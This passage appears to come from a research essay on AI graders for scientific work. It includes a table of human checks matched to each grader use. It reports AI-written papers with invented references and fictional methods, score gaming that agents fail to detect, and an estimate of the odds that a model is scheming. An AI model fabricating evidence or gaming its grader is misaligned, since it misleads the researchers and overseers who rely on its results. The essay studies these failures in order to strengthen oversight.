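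In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026), a trained model much smaller than GPT-5 reached 77% accuracy, compared with 61% for GPT-5. A version that explained its reasoning reached 71%, so the most accurate grader gave no reasons for a person to check.

Both studies define the better idea as the one with the higher benchmark score. A grader trained on this definition could help a lab decide which of two methods to test first, but the training doesn't teach it to judge whether a problem is worth studying or whether a test result means that a system is safe. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trains a model on citations to teach it broader judgment, though citations are an imperfect measure of quality.

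Skill at predicting measurable results might carry over to judgments that nobody can check. Bowkis and colleagues take this possibility seriously, but say that confirming it requires either a good theory of when skills carry over or a way to evaluate those judgments. Another option is to split a hard judgment into easier ones, for example by having two models debate it. But someone still has to combine the answers, and existing methods for doing so don't account for answers that share a mistaken assumption.

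### Where people and experiments are still needed

A grader's role should shrink as its mistakes become more costly and harder to reverse.

| Use | What the grader can do | Check outside the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Discarding proposals with broken methods | Make most rejections | People read a random sample of the rejects |
| Choosing among sound proposals | Suggest which to read first | People decide, using small trial experiments where possible |
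| Comparing methods on benchmarks | Check code against fixed rules | Hidden tests and a fresh run of the winner |
| Rewarding agents in training | Supply the reward for a limited time | Experts grade samples without knowing the grader's scores, and training stops if quality falls |
| Approving a paper's findings | Point out possible errors | People examine the logs and code, and another team repeats the key experiments |
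| Approving a safety assessment | Point out gaps and shared assumptions | People decide, using measured outcomes wherever these are safe to obtain |

Overseers need to do more than read finished papers carefully. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes an audit of 75 AI-written papers, in which none of the existing systems reliably produced papers whose evidence passed the audit. Up to 21% of references were invented, and some method sections were fictional.

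Agents can help repeat experiments, but they shouldn't be the only check. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that current research agents can't reliably locate where a system has gamed its score. It also found that people were still pivotal in coming up with ideas, at least when the task was to create benchmarks.

The most useful papers for human reviewers to seek out in their limited time are those that don't depend on the same assumption as the rest. In the example of the ten papers, ten more based on the same theory would leave the probability of scheming at about 9%, but one equally reassuring paper that didn't depend on the theory would lower it to 4.8%.
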